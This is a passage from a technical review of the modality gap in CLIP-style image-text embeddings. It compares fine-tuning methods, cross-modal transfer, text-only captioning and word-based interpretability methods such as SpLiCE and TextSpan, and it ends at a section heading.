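Training the encoders to produce a smaller gap can change what they learn, whereas a shift applied after training can only rearrange what they have already learned. The results of such training vary more than those of shifts applied afterwards. Mager and colleagues describe two earlier attempts as successful. *It's Not a Modality Gap* added alignment and uniformity terms to the loss and reported better zero-shot classification. *Mitigate the Gap* contrasted images with other images and reported better retrieval and performance on other tasks.

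Mager and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on MSCOCO. One model used the standard loss with a learnable temperature that started at 0.01. For another, they gradually raised the temperature to 0.70. They also reran the method from *It's Not a Modality Gap* and trained three models with xNCE, which swaps the image and text embeddings in some pairs before computing the loss. R@1 in the table is for finding the caption that belongs to an image, and the last two columns give zero-shot accuracy:

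| Fine-tuning method | Gap | R@1 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.83% | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.67% | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| Added alignment and uniformity terms | 0.12 | 76.31% | 50.7% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.82% | 61.1% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 5% swapped | 0.08 | 75.65% | 57.4% | 50.7% |
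| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 75.18% | 55.2% | 46.3% |

The size of the gap is a poor guide to accuracy in these models. Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs and adding the alignment and uniformity terms both left a gap of 0.12, but the model with swapped pairs was 10.4 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. A temperature of 0.70 and swapping half the pairs both almost eliminated the gap, but ImageNet accuracy was 15.5 per cent with the higher temperature and 46.3 per cent with the swapped pairs.

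The high temperature also cut R@1 by 26 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the loss as about 15. The loss in classification accuracy grew with the number of classes, from 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to 24.8 on CIFAR-100 and 36.4 on ImageNet (1,000 classes). This fits Wang and Liu's analysis, since a higher temperature puts less weight on the closest wrong answers during training, which gives the model less practice at fine distinctions. On this account, the temperature itself would cause the loss of accuracy, and the smaller gap would be a side effect.

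Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs gave the best zero-shot accuracy on all four datasets that Mager and colleagues tested. It beat the standard loss by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on ImageNet and 0.7 on Caltech-101, though the Caltech-101 gain was smaller than the variation between runs of the standard model. Retrieval hardly changed, so the gap of 0.88 was evidently not needed for good retrieval.

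Two details make the gains harder to interpret. Mager and colleagues tried several starting temperatures for xNCE and chose 0.02, while the standard loss started at 0.01, so part of the improvement may come from the temperature. Fine-tuning on MSCOCO also seems to have damaged general recognition in all these models. Without fine-tuning, CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into coarser patches, scored 63.34 per cent on ImageNet in tests by Yi and colleagues. The xNCE model's 54.0 per cent may therefore reflect less forgetting, rather than an improvement on the original CLIP from closing the gap.

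The results of the rerun of *It's Not a Modality Gap* also conflict with the benefit that paper reported. The added terms lowered zero-shot accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 8.3 points, although they gave the highest R@1 for finding an image's caption. R@1 for finding an image from its caption was slightly lower than with the standard loss, and training took 25 to 30 per cent longer. Different training settings could explain the conflict, so the benefit may not carry over to other setups.

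Alignment and uniformity don't predict the accuracies in the table well either. As the share of swapped pairs rose from 1 to 50 per cent, paired embeddings moved closer together, improving the alignment score from 0.83 to 0.48, but ImageNet accuracy fell. Uniformity also got worse, which might explain the fall. But the model with the added terms had the best uniformity and good alignment, and still did worse on ImageNet than any xNCE model. Both scores come from MSCOCO embeddings, which may not show how well a model separates classes that rarely appear in that dataset.

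Some of these methods most clearly improved the grouping of images by the objects they contain. Mager and colleagues trained a linear layer to detect MSCOCO's 80 object categories from the image embeddings and scored it by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. The score was 18.2 with the standard loss, 28.9 with half the pairs swapped, 60.0 with the added terms and 70.5 at the high temperature. These results are consistent with the title claim of *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*.

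The standard model probably encoded the objects despite its low score, since it classified photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes with 51.9 per cent accuracy. At a low temperature the embeddings are tightly bunched, which makes them hard for a linear layer with a fixed learning rate to use. Closing the gap doesn't seem to be enough to fix this, because swapping 1 per cent of the pairs removed most of the gap but left the image score at 17.9.

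## Whether text and image vectors can stand in for each other

Describing an image embedding in words assumes that directions in the shared space have the same meaning for images and text. For example, a direction that separates captions about dogs from captions about cats should also separate photos of dogs from photos of cats. Researchers can test this by training a program on one modality's embeddings and running it on the other's. These programs work fairly well for broad categories, even without closing the gap, but poorly for details such as which of two objects is red.

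### Classifiers that change modality

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, trained classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings and then gave them text embeddings without any retraining. The task was to say which of 80 kinds of object an MSCOCO photograph or its caption contained. The score, macro F1, balances false alarms against missed objects for each kind of object and averages the 80 results, with 1 as a perfect score. They also trained on texts and tested on images, and repeated both tests with mean-centring. These are the results for linear classifiers:

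| Trained on | Tested on the same modality | Tested on the other | Tested on the other, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.617 |
| Texts | 0.663 | 0.483 | 0.477 |

Classifiers trained on images scored 0.543 when tested on captions, compared with 0.044 for a classifier with random weights, so most of what they learned carried over. The fairest comparison is with a classifier trained on text, which scored 0.663, because captions leave out some objects and this limits any classifier tested on them. Centring made up about three-fifths of the difference. It didn't help classifiers trained on text and tested on images, although a version of their score that gives common objects more weight rose from 0.532 to 0.578.

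Zhang and colleagues also report that the image-trained classifier gave the same answers for an image and its caption 96.4 per cent of the time. High agreement is easy to reach on this test because most of the 80 objects are missing from any one photograph. The random classifier reached 86.4 per cent, and a classifier that always answered "absent" would reach 100.

On ImageNet, classifiers transferred much better from images to texts than from texts to images. A linear classifier trained on images identified 70.9 per cent of new images and 85.2 per cent of texts such as "A photo of a dog.", which are easier because they contain the class name. A classifier trained on 64,000 such texts identified 99.7 per cent of new texts but only 49.5 per cent of images. Ordinary zero-shot classification, which also uses only texts to define the classes, got about 63 per cent in Yi and colleagues' tests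 of CLIP ViT-B/32, so training on the texts seems to have reduced accuracy on images. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the texts. Many different boundaries can separate a thousand class names in stock phrases, and most of them won't classify photographs well.

### Why a constant gap would do no harm

Zhang and colleagues have a proof that a gap need not affect a linear classifier. Suppose every image embedding equals its caption's embedding plus the same vector $\vec g$, and $\vec g$ is at right angles to all the variation among the images. Each image can then be written as $x=x_\perp+c\,\vec g$, with the same number c for all of them. A classifier with weights W learns to make Wx match a target t, which stands for the correct class and averages zero over the data. If $x_\perp$ also averages zero, the squared error splits into two parts:

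$$\mathbb{E}\|Wx-t\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|Wx_\perp-t\|^2+c^2\|W\vec g\|^2.$$

Only the first part depends on how well the classifier separates the classes, and the component of W along the gap doesn't affect it. With a penalty on large weights, training therefore sets $W\vec g$ to zero. The gap then has no effect on the classifier's output, so an image and its caption get identical scores.

The requirement that $x_\perp$ averages zero doesn't hold for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues checked the coordinates of the average and found a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 512 coordinates, that gives a vector of length about 0.45, two-thirds the length of CLIP's mean image embedding. The conclusion still holds if the classifier can add an adjustable constant to each class's score, because the constants can cancel the average's effect on the scores.

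The other two requirements matter more. If they held exactly, the gap wouldn't have affected the classifier, and centring couldn't have improved the score from 0.543 to 0.617. But CLIP's gap is only roughly orthogonal to the variation among the images, so a classifier can put some weight on it. The gap then adds the same unwanted amount to every text's score for a given class, and centring removes that amount.

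### Finding a vision model's mistakes with text

If text can replace images, a developer can look for a classifier's weak points by writing sentences, without collecting photographs. Zhang and colleagues tried this on classifiers with known faults. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95 per cent of the training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and 95 per cent of the landbirds have land, so a classifier tends to rely on the background. For dSpritesV, a set of simple coloured shapes, they trained a classifier to recognise shapes but showed it only orange triangles and green squares. They then estimated the accuracy for each group from generated sentences and compared it with the accuracy on real images:

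| Group | Estimate from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The text estimates found the groups with the worst errors in both datasets, but they also raised false alarms. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the faults their method correctly identified, although the classifier recognised nearly all the pink triangles. Across all groups in a dataset, the rank correlation between text and image estimates was 0.65 for Waterbirds, 0.70 for dSpritesV and 0.56 for a set of faces.

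Further training on sentences about the weak groups raised accuracy on real photographs of waterbirds on land from 32 to 56 per cent, and of landbirds on water from 65 to 83 per cent. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell by about one point. Because this further training used no images, the improvement is strong evidence that "water" and "land" have similar directions in the two modalities.

The method has limits that have little to do with the gap. Zhang and colleagues note that texture and orientation are hard to put into words. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) adds that a person has to list in advance the attributes to test, and that the method is of limited use for classifiers not built on CLIP's embeddings. Its own method gets the attributes from a language model and uses CLIP as a stand-in for such classifiers.

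### A constant offset plus noise

Real pairs don't all differ by one vector. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, therefore add a random term:

$$x_i-y_i=\vec c+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\vec c$ is the same for every pair and orthogonal to the variation in both modalities, while $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions. They attribute the noise to the contrastive loss, which allows an image vector to be anywhere within a region around its ideal position. The region is larger when the temperature is low.

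To check this on MSCOCO, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy randomly divided the pairs into groups of 100 and found that the average gap was almost the same in every group, at about 0.83. This result is little evidence about individual pairs, because averaging 100 pairs shrinks random differences to a tenth of their size. Random groups would have very similar averages whether the leftover term was noise or something more orderly.

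In the 2023 paper, CLIP's embeddings of an image and its caption were 1.18 apart on average, and the vector between them had a cosine of 0.70 with the average gap. About half of the squared distance (0.70² = 0.49) therefore lies along the gap. The rest of the vector is about 0.85 long, slightly longer than the constant offset of 0.82.

That is a lot of noise if one vector is to stand in for the other. Combined with the average cosines that Liang and colleagues measured, it implies that after mean-centring, a caption is at a distance of about 0.85 from its own image and 1.01 from a random other image. Mean-centring closes the gap between the two sets, but an image and its caption are still nearly as far apart as a random image and caption.

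### Captioning without training images

The offset-plus-noise model suggests a way to train image captioners on text alone. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy trained a small network and the language model GPT-2 to reconstruct a caption from its CLIP embedding. At test time, they replaced the caption's embedding with an image's. To make the swap easier, they subtracted each modality's mean ("collapse") and added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings during training ("corrupt"). They also trained an image generator on images alone and then gave it text. They used ImageBind, which embeds more kinds of data than CLIP, to caption sounds and videos.

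| Steps used | Image captions, CIDEr | Generated images, FID | Sound captions, BLEU-1 | Video captions, BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.0 | 29.8 | 21.8 | 16.7 |
| Centring only | 25.2 | 21.7 | 26.7 | 25.1 |
| Noise only | 87.6 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 25.2 |
| Both | 93.3 | 19.6 | 29.5 | 31.4 |

CIDEr and BLEU-1 measure how closely the wording matches captions written by people, and higher is better. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

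Without centring or added noise, swapping text and image vectors fails badly on photographs. Centring alone, which removes the gap, raised CIDEr to only 25.2, while adding noise and leaving the gap open raised it to 87.6. CapDec, an earlier method that also relied on noise, had reported 91.8, so the advantage of doing both over noise alone is between 1.5 and 5.7 points, depending on which noise result is the baseline. The differences between individual pairs, rather than the gap, were evidently the main obstacle to captioning with CLIP. For sound and video, centring alone helped about as much as noise alone.

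A captioner trained on exact text embeddings can treat tiny differences between them as meaningful, and then make mistakes when given image embeddings. Adding noise during training teaches it to produce much the same caption for nearby embeddings, so it tolerates image embeddings even though they are poor substitutes for text embeddings. The success of the noise step therefore isn't evidence that the two kinds of embedding are interchangeable. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) found that noise had little effect on which captions its system retrieved for an embedding. This fits the same explanation, since retrieval by similarity doesn't use the captioner.

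### Whether the noise is only noise

Later methods have treated the model as established. *TextME* (2026), which connects other kinds of data to a language model using only text descriptions, describes centred embeddings of text and other data as functionally equivalent. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) uses the model to prove that a system trained only on text will do nearly as well on video as on text. If $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise in each direction, the loss on video is at most $e^{\nu^2}$ times the loss on text. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to what the video shows.

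Other evidence suggests that the gap is more than a constant offset. *COMET* (2026) examined models for sound and text and found meaningful structure in what remains after removing the offset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gave image and text embeddings the same mean and found that their distributions still differed. The paper's method, which works on individual concepts, made the distributions match, but matching only the means gave better retrieval. Matching the distributions therefore doesn't necessarily bring the right image-text pairs together.

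Random noise would cancel out when averaged over many photos of dogs, so the average dog photo vector would differ from the average dog caption vector only by the modality gap. A systematic difference would remain however many examples one averaged. For example, captions about dogs might focus on ownership, while the photos mostly show fur and grass.

### Broad classes and close neighbours

In the 2023 paper, the gap between the average image and text vectors for an MSCOCO object had a cosine of 0.94 with the overall gap, well above the 0.70 for single pairs. Some of this agreement is automatic, because photographs often contain several of the objects and the class averages overlap. The cosine was 0.83 for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are narrower and don't overlap in this way. The ImageNet gaps had an average length of 1.00, so a class-specific difference of about 0.56 remained after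 averaging.

A classifier for broad categories can work despite such differences between image and text embeddings. To tell animals from vehicles, it uses each embedding's position along a single direction, so the two modalities need to match only along that direction. An embedding's nearest neighbours depend on its position in every direction, so differences that don't affect the classifier can still change the neighbours' order.

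Suppose photos of dogs are closest to photos of wolves, then cats, lorries and buses, in that order. Texts about dogs might be closest to texts about cats, because both are pets, then wolves, buses and lorries. A boundary between animals and vehicles works equally well for photos and texts. But wolves and cats are in opposite orders, as are lorries and buses, so the two rankings differ on two of the six possible pairs.

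That share, here 0.33, is the normalized Kendall distance, which Schrodi and colleagues used to compare class averages. They found a distance of 0.34 for CLIP on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Every other result was about 0.50, the value expected for unrelated orderings.

If image and text embeddings share broad but not fine structure, that can explain a fairly high distance, but not one of 0.50. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. If the image and text embeddings both separated these two groups but ordered everything else at random, the distance would be 0.23. With 100 classes, if they matched only on which ten other classes were closest to each class, the distance would fall to 0.41. Taken literally, SigLIP's result on CIFAR-10 means that its image and text embeddings don't both place cats closer to dogs than to ships.

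This conflicts with the successful transfer of classifiers and with *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026), which compares embeddings with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Image embeddings partly followed the WordNet hierarchy even before training, and text embeddings came to follow it during training. The paper proves that, under a simplified loss, the text embeddings acquire this arrangement from the image embeddings. If both modalities place dogs among animals, their neighbour orderings can't be unrelated. The Kendall distances may reflect a detail of how the test ranked the classes, so they are weak evidence against transfer.

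### Which colour belongs to which object

Tests on pictures with two objects give better evidence that fine details don't transfer. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked CLIP to choose between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three sets of computer-generated pictures, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

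They then looked for the missing information within each modality. For each kind of object, they trained one linear classifier on image embeddings and another on text embeddings to predict the object's colour or other attribute, and tested them on combinations absent from the training data. Accuracy was 95 to 99 per cent for images and 99 to 100 per cent for texts. It was only 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for texts with encoders they had trained to ignore which colour went with which object, so the classifiers weren't just detecting which colours were present.

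Both of CLIP's encoders therefore record that the square is orange, but along different directions. Someone who found the "orange square" direction in the text embeddings and looked for it in the image embeddings would wrongly conclude that the image embeddings lacked this information. Koishigarina and colleagues found that multiplying the text embeddings by a single matrix, trained with correct and swapped captions, substantially improved CLIP's matching of images and captions. Shifting or mean-centring the embeddings can't do this, because neither changes the directions.

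*CAST* (2026) supports a similar position on theoretical grounds. It argues that a well-trained CLIP model has a linear map from the text embedding of a class to the average embedding of its images, and that a map fitted on known classes should also work for new ones. If such a map is needed, a text anchor used without it can point in a somewhat different direction from the image feature it is meant to name.

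### Turning an image into a text vector

In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether text embeddings can replace image embeddings by building a text substitute for each image. In this form of modality inversion, they gave the text encoder the words "a photo of" followed by an invented word, represented by a list of numbers. They kept both encoders fixed and adjusted the numbers until the text embedding was as similar as possible to the image's. They also did the reverse, adjusting up to four invented image patches to match a caption's embedding as closely as possible.

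The text-side vectors were better than the originals for finding similar images and worse for zero-shot classification. The table gives mean average precision for retrieval over 15 datasets and accuracy for classification over 11:

| Model | Retrieval, image vector | Retrieval, text-side vector | Classification, image vector | Classification, text-side vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 61.9% | 56.4% |
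| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 69.4% | 66.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 75.1% | 66.3% |

The retrieval test changed only the query, so it compared the text-side vector with ordinary image embeddings. The classification test compared that vector with class names, so both sides were texts. Mistretta and colleagues conclude that CLIP-type models give reliable similarities between an image and a text, but not between two images or two texts. Imitating captions with image patches similarly improved searches for other captions of the same picture, raising the score from 37.7 to 40.6 for CLIP ViT-B/32.

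Similarities between two images or between two texts may be unreliable because the contrastive loss never compares such pairs. If a photo has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with each of two captions, the captions' similarity with each other could be anything from −0.82 to 1. On this view, an image's nearest neighbors among other images are a poor guide to what its embedding represents, and comparing it with text is safer.

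### A challenge to the explanation

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, accept that image similarities can give poor search results but dispute the reason. They repeated one of the earlier paper's demonstrations on a simple collection of cat and dog photos. Searching with CLIP's image embeddings scored 87.1, and searching with text scored 99.3. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored 81.8 and 84.3. A missing image-to-image objective can't explain CLIP's lower score with images if models trained with one do worse. SigLIP2 adds such an objective to SigLIP's, but the spread of its image similarities was almost the same.

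They argue that the task is ambiguous. A photo of a cat on a sofa may reasonably be closer to a photo of a dog on a sofa than to one of a cat in a garden, and this counts as an error only under the dataset's labels. Inversion represents an image as one invented word, which they say keeps the cat and discards the sofa. To test this, they skipped inversion and projected image embeddings onto the directions along which the embeddings of texts such as "a photo of a dog" vary most. They report that this achieves the best performance on retrieval and on classification from a few examples.

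This explanation fits a detail in the earlier experiments. When Mistretta and colleagues used four invented words instead of one, retrieval was best after 17 adjustment steps, then declined towards the score of the original image embedding as the words captured more of the picture. But they attribute the decline to the vector drifting out of the text region, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

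Their two other controls are also inconclusive. Inversion gave almost no benefit in SLIP, a model trained with an added image-to-image loss. In a CLIP model fine-tuned at a temperature of 1 to close the gap, inversion lowered the average score on five datasets from 27.0 to 24.2. But both models were much weaker at retrieval even without inversion. SLIP scored about 5 on a dataset of cars where CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 24.6, and CLIP fine-tuned at a temperature of 0.01 averaged 39.3 on the same five datasets. Inversion may have failed to help because these models had less useful text encoders.

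Herzog and Wang also respond to the argument that captions leave image embeddings free to vary. A single caption doesn't determine an image's position, but the image has a similarity to every caption. Its exact similarities to 512 linearly independent text embeddings are enough to calculate the image embedding, and hence its similarity to every other image. Training doesn't fix these similarities exactly, though, because it only requires the correct caption to score slightly higher than the others. The calculation also magnifies errors when text embeddings are close together. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.99, they are 0.14 apart, and an error of 0.01 in the difference between an image's similarities to them moves the calculated image embedding by about 0.07.

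The algebra fails completely in directions along which text embeddings don't vary, and Yi and colleagues found such directions in CLIP. An image embedding's component along one of these directions adds the same amount to its similarity with every text, so comparing captions can't reveal it.

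## Explaining image embeddings with words

Researchers describe image embeddings in words in several ways, although comparisons with text can miss part of an embedding. Some write the embedding as a sum of word embeddings, while others feed an image's similarities to a list of words into a classifier. Others attach phrases to parts of the image encoder, or learn directions automatically and name them afterwards. The constant part of the modality gap can distort these descriptions, but mean-centring removes it, and some methods are unaffected by it. Centring can't fix most of the remaining problems.

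### Four ways a description can fail

A cosine similarity of 0.25 between a photo of a dog and the word "dog" can be a good match, because CLIP's cosines between images and texts rarely exceed 0.4. The score is not a degree of presence, so a low value doesn't mean that the photo hardly shows a dog. A high score can also mislead. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, reports an average cosine of 0.87 between a word and the same word after "not", so a photo that matches "glasses" well is likely to match "not glasses" well too.

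Some words score high for every image, as "picture" did in the four-dimensional example. A photo may also contain something that no phrase captures, such as a dog's exact pose. And a word can describe the photo accurately without affecting the model's output. For example, the description of a dog on a lead might include "leash", although the model would label the photo "dog" even without that information.

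| Failure | Does centring help? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A similarity read as a degree of presence | Partly | Compare scores on new photos labelled as showing or not showing the thing |
| A word that scores high for all images | Yes, if the average comes from suitable images | Score the word on unrelated photos |
| Image content that no phrase captures | No | Subtract the words' contribution and try to predict labels from the rest |
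| A plausible word with no effect on the output | No | Remove the word and see whether the prediction changes more than when a random word is removed |

After centring, a score of zero means the word fits this image no better than it fits the average image, though the score still isn't a probability.

Another useful control replaces the word embeddings with random vectors to show whether a result depends on the words at all. Shuffling the names among the same vectors can't show whether the names are correct, because the calculation uses only the vectors and gives the same result. Detecting wrong names requires labels or human judges.

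### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of web images. It consists of the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, without near-duplicates. SpLiCE approximates the image embedding with a weighted sum of a few of these 15,000 text anchors.

It deals with the gap first. It subtracts the average MSCOCO image from the image embedding and the average anchor from every anchor, then scales the results to length 1. Write z for the centred image and C for the matrix whose columns are the centred anchors. SpLiCE then finds the weights w that minimise

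$$\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total weight, so a larger λ leaves fewer words. With λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, a typical image gets 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Adding the average image embedding back to Cw and scaling the result to length 1 gives an embedding that can replace the original.

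These weights are not similarities, and a word can get a weight of zero even when the thing it names is in the image. Suppose a photo's centred embedding has a cosine of 0.40 with "bicycle" and 0.37 with "bike", the two words have a cosine of 0.85, and λ is 0.25. If no other word matters, "bicycle" gets a weight of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. After subtracting 0.15 times the "bicycle" embedding, the remainder has a dot product of 0.37 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.24 with "bike". This is below λ, so "bike" gets a weight of zero although it fits the photo almost as well as "bicycle" does.

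Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE without centring and report that centring was necessary on all three of their measures: zero-shot accuracy, the similarity between the reconstruction and the original embedding, and the closeness of the chosen words to human captions. This is unsurprising because uncentred text anchors lie in a narrow cone. A sum of them with non-negative weights stays inside the cone they span, so it can't reach images that lie elsewhere.

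They also decomposed the average image embedding to check that centring doesn't remove useful content. The resulting words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general. However, that average came from the everyday photos in MSCOCO. In measurements by Restrepo and colleagues, CLIP's chest X-ray embeddings are so alike that their average contains most of what any one of them contains. Centring X-rays on the MSCOCO average could therefore leave them all with much the same description, whereas centring them on their own average would remove what they have in common.

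### What the sum leaves out

The loss in accuracy depends on the dataset. Bhalla and colleagues found that, with 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy fell from 90 to 86 per cent on Caltech-101 and from 67 to 66 per cent on SUN397, a set of scenes. On VOC 2007, a set of everyday objects, it fell from 92 to 83 per cent.

A later test found larger losses. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, compared SpLiCE with their own method, GRACE, using CLIP ViT-B/32:

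| Test | Original embedding | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 61.9% | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| Finding captions on MSCOCO, R@1 | 51.9% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
| Finding captions on Flickr30k, R@1 | 67.2% | 36.4% | 48.5% |
| Agreement with the original's ImageNet predictions | – | 51.3% | 60.2% |

If the words are meant to explain the model, agreement with the original embedding matters more than accuracy, because words can describe a picture well without describing what CLIP encoded about it. In the same comparison, EXPLAIN-R, which gets its evidence from a separate captioning model, reached 50.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, higher than GRACE, but agreed with the original embedding only 50.2 per cent of the time.

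Peirone and colleagues attribute the limits of exact reconstruction to the modality gap and to the different geometries of images and text. The constant offset between the two can't be the whole explanation, since SpLiCE removes it by centring the embeddings. But Peirone and colleagues write SpLiCE's objective without the centring step, so their test may not have included it.

GRACE starts from the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each word embedding. Synonyms can make these scores positive for many words, so a small network learns to scale down the scores of irrelevant words. A softmax converts the scores into weights, and a learned rotation moves the weighted sum of word embeddings towards the image embeddings. The model is trained to preserve the similarities between images rather than reproduce each embedding exactly. A rotation can move the text region onto the image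 region, but it applies equally to every word, so it can't correct words individually.

Describing an image with only a few words also loses detail. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 55.2 per cent. But a sum of 512 suitable vectors can match almost any 512-dimensional embedding, whatever the vectors stand for, so this result doesn't show that the words are right. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) also found that its reconstructions improved with more concepts. With the same number of concepts, they were worse for ViT-L/14, which has 768 dimensions, than for ViT-B/32.

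Words gave much better zero-shot accuracy than 15,000 random vectors, but the embeddings reconstructed from words were often no closer to the originals than those reconstructed from random vectors. In both cases, part of the similarity to the originals comes from the average image embedding that SpLiCE adds back. Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.3 between two image embeddings, so the average embedding alone would typically have a cosine of about 0.55 with an image embedding.

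The SpLiCE paper suggests that the part of an image embedding its words leave out is non-semantic, such as camera position and lighting. But in the paper's own examples, SpLiCE gave one photo the phrase "macro shot" and another "blackandwhite bw", so words can capture some of how a picture was taken. The missing part might also contain meaningful things that have no short name, or things that images and texts encode along different directions, as Koishigarina and colleagues found for information about which colour belongs to which object. Training classifiers on what remains after subtracting the words would help distinguish these possibilities.

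Some losses come from the vocabulary. ImageNet includes species such as the red-breasted merganser, which two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but a merganser can then be described as "red-breasted merganser", which explains little about why the model recognised it.

### Classifiers that use words as inputs

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that receives an image only as a list of concept scores. Early versions learned these scores from human labels. A CLIP-type model can compute them without labels by measuring the image's similarity to text anchors such as "wings", "wheels" and "fur". A linear layer then combines the scores into a result for each class, and a user can see how much each anchor contributed.

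The constant part of the gap does not reduce the accuracy of such a classifier, because training can cancel it by adjusting the constant added to each class's score. But it can distort the explanation of a prediction. If a user multiplies each raw score by its weight to find the most important anchors, an anchor with a high average score can appear to contribute heavily to every prediction. Subtracting each anchor's average score corrects this.

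Accuracy is also poor evidence that the anchors explain the predictions. If the anchors include 512 linearly independent vectors, the linear layer can combine their scores to reproduce any linear classifier on the 512-dimensional embedding, so random vectors would do as well as words. Comparing words with random vectors is more informative when the classifier is limited to a few anchors.

People's ratings have a different weakness, because raters judge how well a word such as "leash" suits a photo without seeing whether the model used it. Bhalla and colleagues showed participants 20 ImageNet photos with the six most important concepts from SpLiCE and from two bottleneck methods. The participants rated SpLiCE's concepts as significantly more relevant to the images and more informative. The study was also limited to photos that the models had classified correctly, where a sensible list of words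 is easiest to produce.

### Phrases for attention heads

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the parts that produce an image embedding, whereas the methods so far describe the finished embedding. Each layer of a Vision Transformer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the image. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum of contributions, including one from each head. These contributions lie in the same space as the text embeddings, so they can be compared with phrases.

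To find out which parts matter, they replaced each part's contribution with its average over ImageNet, which removes any information specific to an individual image. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect on zero-shot accuracy. In ViT-L/14, these layers contain 64 heads.

Their algorithm, TextSpan, chooses phrases for one head at a time from a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It works as follows:

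1. Take the head's output for many images, and compute its dot product with every phrase.
2. Choose the phrase whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that phrase's direction from the head's outputs and from the other phrases.
4. Repeat until there are enough phrases.

The third step stops near-synonyms from filling the list. The second makes the method insensitive to a constant offset. If $c_k$ is the head's output for image k, t is a phrase and g is any fixed vector, then

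$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[t\cdot(c_k+g)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[t\cdot c_k\big].$$

Scoring high for all images doesn't help a phrase, because the algorithm only counts differences between images. But it doesn't correct for the length of each phrase's embedding within the head's output space. A longer embedding produces larger dot products, so the algorithm can choose its phrase even if that phrase doesn't describe the variation better than others.

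Many of the lists had a clear theme. One head's list included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and other heads had lists about colours, numbers or places. Some lists had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the heads with these lists may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right phrases, or that several heads may work together.

They tested the phrases by keeping only the part of each head's output that its phrases could express, and replacing everything outside the last four attention layers with its average. With 60 phrases per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 per cent for the intact model. This is limited evidence that the phrases describe what the heads do, because 60 phrases can cover nearly all the directions in which a head's output varies, whatever the phrases mean. Each head in ViT-L/14 computes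 only 64 numbers before a fixed matrix maps them into the larger space, so its output can vary in only about 64 directions. Comparing different sources of phrases gives more useful evidence. At every size from 10 to 60 phrases per head, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors.

### Features that respond to one modality

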